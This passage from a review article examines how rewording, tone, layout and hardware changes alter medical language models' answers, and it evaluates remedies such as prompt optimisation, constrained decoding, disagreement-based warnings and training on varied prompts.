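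The problem also affects closed models. GPT-4o was the most accurate model on the original cases, at 91.7%, but its accuracy fell by 10.1 points across all cases when they were rewritten in a colourful tone. The drop was about 5.4 points on cases with a stable physician majority. Llama 3.3 70B, which a hospital could run itself, had nearly the same average loss as GPT-4o in the table above.

In one case, a cancer patient reported a week of difficulty and pain when swallowing and asked whether this was a side effect. The uncertain version said "some difficulty" and asked whether it was "likely" a side effect. The physicians recommended a visit and a test for both versions, but four of the five models dropped both recommendations for the uncertain version.

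The word "some" makes the problem sound slightly milder. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged yes-or-no decision does not prove that two texts are clinically equivalent. A physician could answer "yes" to both but want to see one patient today and the other next week. The swallowing example is still a serious failure, because the models no longer recommended care that the physicians considered necessary.

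### How steady the physicians were

The physicians' change of 0.8 points is small partly because of how the researchers selected the cases. They kept a case only if the majority of the three physicians gave the same answer to both versions, so at least two had to answer the rewritten version correctly. They did not select cases by the models' answers.

The excluded cases show more disagreement. Depending on the question and the rewrite, the physicians' majority answer changed in about 9% to 27% of cases. On the question about managing at home, it changed in 23% of cases even when only the patient's gender was altered.

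The wording may not have caused all of these changes. Different physicians read the two versions, and two panels can disagree about identical text. No second panel read the originals, so the study has no baseline for how often physicians disagree when the wording is the same.

The next table shows the average change in accuracy across the three questions, in percentage points, when patient descriptions were rewritten in a colourful tone. It includes the cases on which the physicians' majority answer changed.

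| Rater | Reddit messages | Cancer patients' messages |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | −5.0 | −4.9 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | −10.1 | −10.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | −12.0 | −16.0 |
| MedGemma 27B | −5.3 | +1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −5.3 | −4.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | −14.4 | −19.6 |

By this measure, Llama 3.3 70B was about as steady as the physicians. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the physicians because their own votes on the original defined the correct answer. This raised their starting score, so some decline was likely even with unchanged text. The evidence that Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 are less steady than physicians is much stronger than the evidence about Llama.

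Even the large losses may not be entirely due to wording. DeepSeek-R1 lost between 21 and 24 points on the question about seeing a clinician with every kind of rewrite, although swapping "he" for "she" and adding "really" are very different changes. A common cause, such as a difference in how the software handled original and rewritten texts, would produce this pattern. The researchers could have tested for this by having GPT-4o copy the cases unchanged. DeepSeek also built its 32B model on Qwen 2.5 32B, so the two worst results are not independent.

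Some answers are also missing. Five models, three runs and three questions should give 45 answers per scenario, or 280,440 in total, but the study lists 226,191. Nearly all the missing answers are for the exam and dermatology cases, and the paper does not explain why. The results for tone are less likely to be affected because they come only from patients' messages, where the answers are almost complete.

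### Gender and the direction of the errors

Gourabathina and colleagues excluded cases that mentioned pregnancy, sex-specific organs or similar terms before they changed the patient's gender. A patient's sex can still matter in the remaining cases because it affects how likely some diseases are, so the physicians' decisions are a better check of whether the answer should change than a comparison of the texts.

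The researchers report that MedGemma was less accurate for female patients. On the question of seeing a clinician, it scored 8.5 points lower on cases originally about women than on those originally about men. After the patients' genders were swapped, it still scored 5.5 points lower on the cases originally about women. If the gap came from a bias against patients described as female, the swap should have reversed it. Most of the gap remained, so the women's cases were probably harder for the model for some other reason.

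The 2025 and 2026 studies also differ on which way the models err. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), altered messages made the models more likely to withhold care. In the 2026 study, most models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and rewriting often made this worse. The answer format may explain part of the difference. In 2025, the models wrote free-text advice, which another language model converted to yes-or-no answers, while in 2026 they answered the three questions directly.

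## What the experiments share, and how far their figures can be compared

The effects reported so far range from a few points to almost the whole scale. Much of that range comes from differences in experimental design, which the table compares.

| Study | Models | Task | What changed | Prompts | Test items | Scoring | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sclar and colleagues | LLaMA-2, Falcon, GPT-3.5 | 53 short general tasks | Layout | 10 to 320 in most tests | Up to 1,000 per task | Mostly option-token | Median spread 7.5 points with ten formats; up to 87.6 with 320 |
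| Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues | Seven, 7–13B | 16 tasks on hospital records | Clinicians' instructions | 12 | 86 patients in five test sets | Option-token; exact match | Gap of up to 0.6 AUROC |
| Hager and colleagues | Three, 70B | Diagnosis of abdominal pain | Wording; order of results | 5; 6 | 2,400 patients | Generated text, synonyms accepted | Up to 16 and 18 points on one condition |
| Hariprasad | Five, 2–7B | Exam questions | Style and persona | 5 | 200 in each of three sets | First letter in the reply | Spread of up to 22.5 points |
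| Harada | Three, 12–20B | Emergency cases | Tone, urgency, persona and others | 21 | 6 cases, 3 timepoints | Distance between probabilities | Mean distance 0.13 to 0.31 |
| Sadanandan and Behzadan | MedGemma 4B | Exam questions | Reasoning and examples | 5 | 4,183 | First letter in the reply | Falls of 5 to 12 points |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Three, 4–12B | Triage | Letter or free text | 2 | 60 cases | Letter; judge models | Free text 10 points lower to 17 higher |
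| *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* | 16, 1.5–8B | Exam and diagnosis questions | Description of the patient | About 9 rewrites | 200 | Option-token | 7% to 17% of answers changed |
| Gourabathina and colleagues | Five, one of them closed | Triage decisions | Patient's gender and tone | 4 kinds of rewrite | 1,954 cases | Agreement with physicians | Mean fall of 1 to 14 points |

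All of these studies used exam questions, invented cases, or existing records and messages, and none followed patients whose care depended on the answers. Most changed one feature of the prompt at a time, but a hurried message may contain several typos and an unusual phrase.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with typos, stray punctuation, added context and paraphrases. Some pairs of these changes, applied in turn to MMLU questions, lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either change alone.

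### One set of answers, several measures

A model's accuracy can have a spread of zero across wordings even if its answers reverse completely. In *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026) asked four small image models whether each of 100 chest X-rays, half of which showed pneumonia, showed the disease. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, was right 50% of the time under all six wordings, the same score a model would get by answering yes to every X-ray or no to every X-ray.

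Its F1 scores reveal that the answers were far from stable. With lettered options, F1 was 0, so the model must have called every X-ray clear. When the prompt asked directly whether pneumonia was present, F1 was 0.67. At 50% accuracy, that is possible only if the model reported pneumonia in every image, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1:

F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.67

Between these two prompts, accuracy changed by 0 points and the flip rate was 100%.

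The flip rate can be larger than the difference in accuracy but never smaller, because every percentage point gained or lost requires at least one changed answer per hundred. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) therefore reports both.

The average fall in score depends on which prompt is the baseline. When Romanou and colleagues paraphrased the questions for Llama 3.1 8B, the worst paraphrase scored the same as the original on average. The best and worst paraphrases were still 3.2 points apart, because some paraphrases scored higher than the original.

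Harada's distances can't be converted into any of these units, because they measure differences between probabilities without using an answer key and don't show whether the model's first choice changed.

Romanou and colleagues also calculate what share of the variance in right and wrong answers comes from the prompt. Suppose a model always gets 40 of 100 questions right, always gets 30 wrong, and gets the other 30 right with half of the prompts. Its average accuracy is 55%, and the share is:

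total variance = 0.55 × 0.45 ≈ 0.248  
variance from the prompt = 0.30 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075  
share = 0.075 / 0.248 ≈ 30%

Prompts explained roughly half the variance for most of the open-weight models tested and over a quarter for the closed ones. Explaining half the variance doesn't mean that prompts can halve a model's score. Accuracy could be 55% with every prompt if gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others.

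### What chance alone produces

Suppose a model can answer 45% of all questions of a certain kind, whichever of five prompts it receives. A test of 200 questions will rarely give exactly 45%, because some samples are easier than others. The standard error, which is the typical size of this deviation, is:

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 200) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 points

If each prompt had its own sample of 200 questions, the best of the five would beat the worst by about 8 points on average, although all five are equally good. The gap grows with the number of prompts:

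| Equally good prompts | Average gap between best and worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points |
| 5 | 8 points |
| 10 | 11 points |
| 20 | 13 points |
| 100 | 18 points |

Most researchers give every prompt the same questions, so no prompt benefits from an easier sample. Chance then enters only through the questions that the model gets right with one prompt and wrong with another. If two prompts are equally good, each of these questions is like a coin toss between them. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses this idea. With 40 such questions out of 200, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is:

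√40 / 200 ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 points

The average gap between the best and worst of five equally good prompts then falls from 8 points to about 5, and to below 4 with 20 such questions.

The largest gap in Hariprasad's study was on PubMedQA, where Phi-3 Mini scored 22.5 points higher with the formal prompt than with the direct one. Even if the model had been right with one prompt and wrong with the other on half of the 200 questions, the standard error of the gap would be only 5 points. The gap is therefore at least 4.5 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be due to chance, even for the largest gap among the 120 pairs of prompts in the table.

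Gemma 2 scored 4 points lower on MedQA with the physician persona, but that is a difference of 8 questions and could be due to chance. If the model's results differed between the two prompts on 40 questions, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

Swings of about 20 points in medical image models also seem too large to be due to chance. In the study by McLaughlin and colleagues, MedGemma 4B judged 56 of the 100 X-rays correctly when "Pneumonia" was option A and 75 when it was option B. The F1 scores imply that it found 6 of the 50 pneumonia cases in the first order and 25 in the second, with no false positives in either. The 19-point gap is at least 3.4 standard errors.

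The general model Gemma had an even larger swing, but for a different reason. It answered correctly for 56 X-rays when the prompt gave lettered options, but for only 15 when the prompt asked directly about pneumonia, because it declined to answer for 84. A hospital would handle a refusal differently from a wrong diagnosis, so the two should not count as the same kind of instability.

A change too large to be due to chance may still have a cause other than the wording. MedGemma scored 5.7 points lower with step-by-step prompts on 4,183 questions, a drop of nearly seven standard errors, but the 256-token limit could have caused much of it.

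### When only the computer changes

A model can also change its answers when the prompt stays the same. D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models*, gave six models 91 five-option questions about hormone disorders in children. They then repeated the test with the four best models on a second computer, using the same prompt and no random sampling.

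Accuracy changed by at most 4.4 points, and no difference was statistically significant. But only 45% to 75% of the answers matched. The table compares this with the effect of a minor rewording on the first computer.

| Model | Same answer after rewording | Same answer on the second computer |
|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 64% | 60% |
| Diabetica-o1 | 52% | 63% |
| Diabetica-7B | 70% | 75% |
| Meditron3-8B | No output | 45% |

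For the first three models, changing the computer altered about as many answers as changing the wording did. Each percentage is uncertain by about plus or minus 10 points, so the differences between the columns mean little. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B was 35% accurate with both wordings, although 36% of its answers differed between the two.

D'Amario and colleagues attribute the shift between computers to different builds of CUDA, the NVIDIA software that runs calculations on graphics cards. But the second computer also had a different graphics card, an RTX 5090 instead of an L40S, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the software and the card.

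Both could affect the answers through rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digit of the sum. In the usual format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different cards and software may add numbers in a different order. If two tokens are nearly tied, the rounding difference can decide which one the model writes.

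An informal check by D'Amario and colleagues fits this explanation. They ran the same model through two functions of the same software library. The replies began identically but diverged later, and some ended with a different option.

The models in this study explained their reasoning, so their replies could diverge at many tokens. Tests that score only the first letter or its probability are probably less affected. Three reviewers without medical training decided which option each reply gave, which may also have added some disagreement.

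Unless each test is repeated, part of an apparent prompt effect may be noise. Romanou and colleagues ran each test only once, so they describe their estimate of the prompt's influence as an upper limit.

### Rankings from one prompt and from many

A hospital that compares two models with a single prompt may choose the wrong one. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 16 instruction-tuned open-weight models with an average of more than 175 checked paraphrases of each task's instruction. On one reasoning task, the model T0pp ranked first with one paraphrase and ninth with another.

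Kendall's W measures how well the rankings agreed, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It was only 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple language tasks and 0.63 to 0.87 on fifteen harder ones. Replacing just one word, "excludes", with "lacks" lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by an average of 28 points but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46.

Chance explains some of this reshuffling, but not all of it. Each paraphrase was tried on at most 100 examples, which gives a standard error of about 5 points near 50% accuracy. If 200 equally good paraphrases were each tested on a separate sample, the best and worst would differ by more than 25 points by chance alone. Differences between instructions were still statistically significant on 21 of the 25 tasks.

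Small prompt changes still affect newer models. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of six Llama and Qwen models in 63% of cases. Even a swap between two nearly tied models counted as a new ranking.

Mizrahi and colleagues recommend trying many prompts and choosing a summary that fits the intended use. If software always inserts the question into the same template, the score with the best template matters most, provided that fresh questions confirm it. If users write their own prompts, the average says more about what they will get. On a rhyming task, Falcon 7B scored 74% with its best prompt but averaged 17%. The researchers' combined score multiplies the best result by one minus its distance from the average:

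0.74 × (1 − (0.74 − 0.17)) ≈ 0.32

The obvious objection to this approach is the cost, since testing 100 prompts in full takes 100 times as many runs as testing one. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, reduce it with a method called PromptEval. In its simplest form, it uses the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing that predicts whether a student will answer a question correctly. Here the prompt takes the place of the student:

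probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

θ measures how well the prompt works and β how hard the question is. For a question with β = 0, a prompt with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of producing the right answer, and one with θ = 0 has a 50% chance. PromptEval tries each prompt on a small selection of questions, balanced so that all prompts and questions appear about equally often. It then estimates every θ and β and predicts the results it hasn't measured. More elaborate versions also use features of the prompt, such as whether it contains a colon.

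On MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, PromptEval accurately estimated the distribution of scores over 100 prompts with as many model runs as it takes to test two prompts in full. It needed few runs to estimate the median but more to estimate the extremes. This matters in medicine, where the lowest scores are of most interest. Polo and colleagues suggest using the score that 95% of prompts exceed to represent the results of a user with no experience of writing prompts.

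PromptEval covers only the prompts it is given, so a list of tidy paraphrases won't represent what clinicians type. Its formula also assumes that a better prompt raises the chance of a right answer on every question. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* attributes 54% of the variability on individual examples to the interaction between a particular wording and a particular example, which casts doubt on that assumption. PromptEval can therefore estimate how average scores vary across prompts, but it is less suited to finding the patients whose answers would change.

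Polo and colleagues also tested 15 open-weight models on MMLU with 100 layouts. Averaged over all 57 subjects, the spread in scores across layouts was small, and Llama 3 70B came first with every layout. Within a single subject, the spread was typically about 10 points.

That difference is about what would be expected from chance. A subject has about 250 questions on average. If switching between any two layouts changed whether the model was right on 20% of those questions, the scores of 100 equally good layouts would spread over about 10 points. Over thousands of questions, these changes would mostly cancel out.

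### Small and inconsistent effects

Rewording often has little effect on average accuracy. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions, and the worst paraphrase lowered the six open-weight models' scores by between 0 and 1.2 points on average. Paraphrases written by a model may be easier than human ones, because models tend to standardise language. Hua and colleagues also found that average scores were stable across templates once a judge model scored the full replies.

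*The Performance of Large Language Models in Extracting Intestinal Symptoms* seems to be further evidence that prompting strategy has a small effect, at least on average. Across its 12 models, mean macro-F1 on 1,000 short descriptions of patients' complaints from Wuhan was 0.47 with the baseline prompt, 0.52 with task instructions and 0.56 with worked examples.

Individual models moved much more:

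| Model | Baseline | Task instructions | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

Across all 12 models, the median gap between the best and worst strategy was about 0.13. Averaging across models hides this gap because the same strategy helped some models and hurt others. A hospital runs one model, so the relevant result for a hospital using Qwen3 8B is that model's range across strategies, from 0.78 to 0.89.

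These gaps may overstate how differently the models interpreted the complaints. The software treated an unreadable reply as "no symptoms", so a strategy that produced invalid JSON would lower the score. A few changed answers about rare symptoms such as rash can also change macro-F1 considerably. The differences were small for Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, although Llama performed consistently poorly.

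### What predicts sensitivity

Larger models tend to be steadier, but size does not reliably predict how steady a particular model will be. The table gives results from Romanou and colleagues in percentage points. For each kind of change, they took the largest fall from the original score on each of six multiple-choice sets and averaged the six falls.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Stray characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase | Average |
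|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |

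The largest model in each open-weight family was steadier than the smallest, but Qwen3 8B did worse than Qwen3 4B. Typos remained a problem at every size. The models differed much more in how they handled stray characters such as quotation marks and line breaks, but a hospital's software could remove many of these before the text reaches the model.

The broadest evidence on size comes from Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, who tested 50 open-weight models. They broke each model's score for the right answer into contributions from combinations of words in the question, then measured how these contributions changed when the layout did. For one combination, the measure is the size of the change divided by the average size of the two contributions. Two of their examples give:

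"lay, eggs": (0.6242 − 0.6076) / 0.6159 ≈ 0.03  
"NOT, lay, eggs, dogs": (0.5175 + 0.0594) / 0.2885 ≈ 2

The maximum score is 2, reached whenever a contribution changes from positive to negative. Average scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen 2.5 72B to 1.75 for Mistral 7B. Within each family, larger models had lower scores. Instruction tuning and worked examples also lowered scores.

The scores measure changes inside the model, not errors. In the cases the researchers examined, 60% to 80% of the important contributions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. The scores correlate with how often the written answer changes, but a hospital can't use them to estimate how many patients a new layout would affect.

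Smaller studies also found that size helps unevenly. *SDoH-Aware Narrative Anchoring Bias in Medical LLMs for Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined medical questions with different personas. Consistency improved at 7 billion parameters, but going from 1.5 to 3 billion brought only small, uneven gains. *SyPS* (2026) tested sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, rather than neutral rewording. A 70-billion-parameter model was the least sensitive, while models of 7 to 14 billion differed widely.

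*Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, however, cites an older test of Llama 2 in which the standard deviation between prompts rose slightly with model size, from 0.133 for the 7-billion-parameter version to 0.156 for the 70-billion one. Newer training may therefore matter as well as size. In the table above, Llama 3.3 70B was steadier on average than Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same number of parameters.

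Medical training had no consistent effect in the matched pairs in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* or in the image models. When McLaughlin and colleagues averaged results over prompts for detecting brain tumours, MedGemma had a higher F1 than Gemma (0.83 against 0.70), but LLaVA-Med had a much lower F1 than LLaVA (0.25 against 0.66).

The evidence on whether reasoning makes models less sensitive to small changes is also mixed. The gpt-oss models lost little accuracy when Cocchieri and colleagues moved the correct option, but DeepSeek-R1 had the largest shifts in Harada's test and the largest losses in the comparison with physicians. Asking a model to reason step by step may help a little, as Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from typos, missing words and extra spaces fell from 2.8 to 2.4 points when it did so.

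Closed-weight models aren't necessarily more stable than open-weight ones. GPT-5 lost more on average than Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.3 70B, although Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

These results are only a rough guide to the largest open-weight models of late 2026. The largest open-weight model that Romanou and colleagues tested has 70 billion parameters, and none of the 50 models that Qin and colleagues tested is newer than Qwen3. Schwethelm and colleagues measured the accuracy of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 on hospital records but didn't vary the wording of the prompts.

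Extrapolating from size alone could be misleading, because many very large models use a mixture-of-experts design. In these models, each token passes through only some parts of the network, while a dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Qin and colleagues found mixture-of-experts models more sensitive than dense ones, even when both used a similar number of parameters per token. They suggest that a small change in the prompt can send the text through different parts of the network. The Qwen3-235B model in Brussels is a mixture-of-experts model, so despite its size it isn't necessarily steadier than a dense model of 32 or 70 billion parameters.

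## Prompt engineering and other remedies that have been tested

Choosing a larger or medically trained model does not reliably solve the problem, so hospitals also need ways to make their model's answers more consistent. Researchers have tried better prompts, restricted reply formats, warnings when answers disagree, further training and changes to the model's internal calculations. Many of these tests measured only accuracy, and a prompt can raise accuracy without making the model less sensitive to rewording.

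### Structured prompts

*Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance* (Chai and Zomorrodi, 2025) tested Medprompt on 36 textbook cases with Llama 3.3 70B and two closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Medprompt shows the model solved examples, asks it to reason step by step, and takes the most common answer across several orderings of the options. At each stage of a case, the models chose from a list of options after seeing the correct answers to the earlier stages.

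Medprompt helped most with choosing diagnostic tests, the hardest stage. When the prompt included examples similar to the case, Llama's score at this stage rose by 17.9 points, and GPT-4o's rose from 30.8% to 50.7%. But GPT-4o's score for listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms fell from 71.1% to 56.0%, and Llama became worse at recommending treatment.

These figures are rough because only 21 cases included the question about tests, and about 30% of those supplied the examples, leaving around 15 for the comparison. Few of the differences were statistically significant. The score was the share of correct options that the model selected, so a prompt that led it to order more tests could score higher even if many of them were unnecessary.

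Some of the losses reported for Medprompt may also come from how the examples were chosen. Chai and Zomorrodi preferred examples that the model had already solved by reasoning step by step, so the remaining test cases included a larger share that it had failed with that method.

Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*. They combined 12 prompting techniques with five medical datasets and seven open-weight models, and ran each combination with ten random seeds. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick favourable comparisons afterwards.

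The techniques were compared with a baseline prompt 176 times across the four main models. After correction for multiple comparisons, accuracy was significantly higher in 52 comparisons and significantly lower in 54. Chance is unlikely to produce so many significant results, so the techniques affect accuracy, but whether they help depends on the model and the task. On average, techniques that asked for deliberate reasoning in a single pass raised accuracy by 1.3 points, while those that made the model check its work over several passes lowered it by 1.5 points, despite the extra computation. The best technique raised accuracy by 2.9 points.

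### Letting software write the prompt

Automatic prompt optimisation replaces a person's trial and error with a search. Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, used a method called GEPA to improve a prompt for finding mistakes in medical notes. Each note was either correct or contained one wrong statement, such as a diagnosis of homocystinuria in a person whose enzyme levels pointed to gout. The search repeats four steps:

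1. The model runs the current prompt on a small batch of training notes.
2. A second model, the reflector, reads the replies and the correct answers, then rewrites the prompt.
3. The software scores the new prompt on separate validation notes, which the reflector never sees.
4. It keeps every prompt that does best on at least one validation note and uses this pool to produce new candidates.

The fourth step preserves prompts that have a mediocre average score but contain a useful rule, which the reflector can combine with rules from other prompts. After the search, the researchers tested the prompt with the best validation score on new notes. These included 597 notes adapted from exam questions and 328 real notes from University of Washington hospitals, with errors added by annotators. The search had used no notes from those hospitals.

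| Model | Exam-based notes, before | Exam-based notes, after | Hospital notes, before | Hospital notes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 60.2% | 70.0% | 53.4% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63.5% | 67.3% | 55.3% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.5% | 61.5% | 53.7% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 55.2% | 64.2% | 53.0% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 54.8% | 52.1% | 52.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 51.1% | 52.1% | 51.8% | 50.0% |

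The three largest models gained more on the hospital notes than on the exam-based ones, so the new prompts were not just fitted to quirks of the training notes. These models still scored below the two doctors who had reviewed the hospital notes for an earlier study, who scored 76.0% and 77.2%. The two smallest models gained almost nothing or got worse.

Much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. With the original prompt, Qwen3 32B reported an error in 76.2% of the correct exam-based notes. The optimised prompts included instructions to be conservative and to accept reasonable variations in practice, which greatly reduced the false alarms but made the models miss slightly more real errors. The emergency-physician persona also changed how readily a model chose one answer. A hospital that considers a missed error worse than a false alarm would need to penalise missed errors more heavily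 in the score that guides the search.

The local models in the study used about 652 hours of GPU time, including the baseline tests. Some searches used GPT-5 as the reflector, and a hospital that did this with its own records would have to send those records outside the hospital. Qwen3 models could also act as reflectors. The search produces a readable prompt that clinicians can check before use. Myles and colleagues did not reword the finished prompts, so their results don't show whether the models became less sensitive to wording.

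The whole search for better prompts can run locally. In *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction*, Chuang, Mody and colleagues (2026) had small models write, check and revise their own prompts for extracting 19 kinds of information from dental notes. Each model produced 20 candidate prompts for each kind and kept up to three, and the software combined everything extracted with any of the chosen prompts. After further training, Qwen 2.5 14B reached an F1 of 0.864 over all items in 1,000 held-out notes.

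The choice among the 20 prompts was less reliable for rare information. If only ten sentences in the training notes contained a given kind of item, eight were used to write the prompts, one for validation and one for the final check. With so few examples, chance could easily determine which prompt ranked first. Using several prompts reduces the dependence on one that ranked first by chance, but it also combines their false positives.

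### Replies that cannot break the format

Constrained decoding prevents many invalid outputs that prompts alone often do not. The deployer supplies a schema that lists the permitted fields and the type of value each can hold. As *ExtractBench* (2026) explains, the software turns the schema into a grammar that determines which tokens may come next. At every step, it rules out all other tokens before the model selects one.

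Suppose a schema allows three values for urgency: "home", "clinic" and "emergency". Without the constraint, the model gives "unclear" a probability of 70%, "home" 16%, "clinic" 8% and "emergency" 6%. The software removes "unclear" and rescales the rest:

home: 0.16 / 0.30 ≈ 53%  
clinic: 0.08 / 0.30 ≈ 27%  
emergency: 0.06 / 0.30 = 20%

The reply is now valid, but the patient gets advice to stay at home from a model that would otherwise have given no judgment. Adding "unclear" to the schema would avoid this mistake, although no schema can ensure that the model picks the right value.

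Requiring output to follow a schema can leave accuracy almost unchanged. In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026), a schema changed the F1 of seven models by between −0.014 and +0.008. Two reasoning models did much worse when the schema applied to their entire reply, and one of them, LLM-jp-4-32B, found no correct items. These models showed modest improvements when they could reason freely and the schema constrained only the final answer, although this set-up also gave them extra tokens.

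*The Constraint Tax* (2026) suggests that small models may do worse with a rigid schema because they may need to write down intermediate steps, and the schema leaves room only for the fields the software uses. Large models can also have trouble when the schema is complex. In *ExtractBench*, GPT-5's pass rate on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0% with the provider's constrained mode.

The guarantee also fails if the reply reaches its token limit before the JSON is complete. If that caused the invalid outputs of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss in Harada's experiment, a grammar alone would not have prevented them.

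Tests of constrained decoding therefore need to score format and content separately, as *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) does. Even then, the content score can count formatting differences as errors. In that study, 13 apparent errors were real, but ten were only differences in formatting, such as a missing full stop after "Inc".

Another approach is to check the model's reply. In *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (2026), a program checks fields, medical code formats, numerical ranges and safety flags, then prompts the local model to correct the fields that failed. If the reply still fails after three rounds, the paper proposes human review. These checks can catch an impossible dose but could miss a plausible dose of the wrong drug.

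### Disagreement as a warning

If a model's mistakes are hard to prevent, a hospital may still be able to detect some of them. Eryılmaz and colleagues asked each question ten times with the same plain prompt and random sampling, and measured how much the answers disagreed. Their measure was entropy, where p is the share of replies that gave a particular answer:

entropy = −(sum over all answers of p × log₂ p)

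Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0. Seven of one answer and three of another give:

−(0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3) ≈ 0.88

The table shows how well entropy separated wrong answers from right ones on four datasets. The last column shows the gain in accuracy when the model answered only the half of the questions where its answers were most consistent.

| Dataset | Task | AUROC | Gain on answered half |
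|---|---|---|---|
| LongHealth | Questions about long patient records | 0.73 | 10.2 points |
| BioASQ | Biomedical questions | 0.69 | 10.3 points |
| PubMedQA | Questions about research abstracts | 0.58 | 4.9 points |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | What happens to emergency patients after their visit | 0.56 | 4.3 points |

Disagreement among a model's own answers was a useful warning of error on the first two datasets but little better than chance on the emergency records, which are closest to a decision about a patient. On LongHealth, the models gave consistent answers 94% of the time when they were right and 77% when they were wrong. On the emergency records, the figures were 83% and 79%.

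Checking a model's answers for disagreement can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, as Gemma 2 did with propranolol in Hariprasad's study. Eryılmaz and colleagues therefore recommend using disagreement to decide which answers need review, and never treating agreement as proof that an answer is correct.

Taking a majority vote over the same ten replies changed accuracy by only 0.15 points. The warning is essentially free, as the researchers describe it, only for a hospital that already runs each question several times. Others would have to run each question ten times instead of once. The warning also measures only random variation under a single wording, so it would miss a model that gives one answer all ten times to one wording and another answer all ten times to a second wording.

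### Training on varied prompts

Further training can change the model itself. *PAFT* (2025) tested over 450 prompts on versions of Llama 3 8B already fine-tuned for particular tasks, and typically fewer than 10% of the prompts came close to the best accuracy. It proposes varying the prompt wording during fine-tuning, then testing the model with wordings it has not seen.

In the comparison by Sadrieh and Štefánik, training on varied wordings helped small models most with their worst prompts. The models were trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 others with different tasks. Scores ranged from 0 to 1 and measured overlap with a reference answer. Compared with training on one wording, training on varied wordings raised the worst-prompt score of Llama 3.2 1B from 0.210 to 0.363 and that of Qwen3 0.6B from 0.308 to 0.449. Several methods lowered the worst-prompt score of Llama 3.1 8B. More elaborate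 methods that directly reward a model for treating different wordings alike worked during training but carried over poorly to new tasks.

Sadrieh's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, offers a possible reason why mixing wordings has limited benefits. In training, each wording pushes the model's parameters in a somewhat different direction. For 57% of the parameters in Llama 3.2 1B, at least two wordings pushed in opposite directions, and averaging the changes cancelled about a fifth of their total. Sadrieh developed two methods that keep only the changes on which most wordings agree.

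These methods roughly halved the variation on individual questions in the two small models. They did not have the same advantage in the two 8-billion-parameter models, where Sadrieh used LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added parameters and uses less computation. The gap between the best and worst prompts also changed little. In one of six printed examples, the trained model gave the same wrong answer with every wording.

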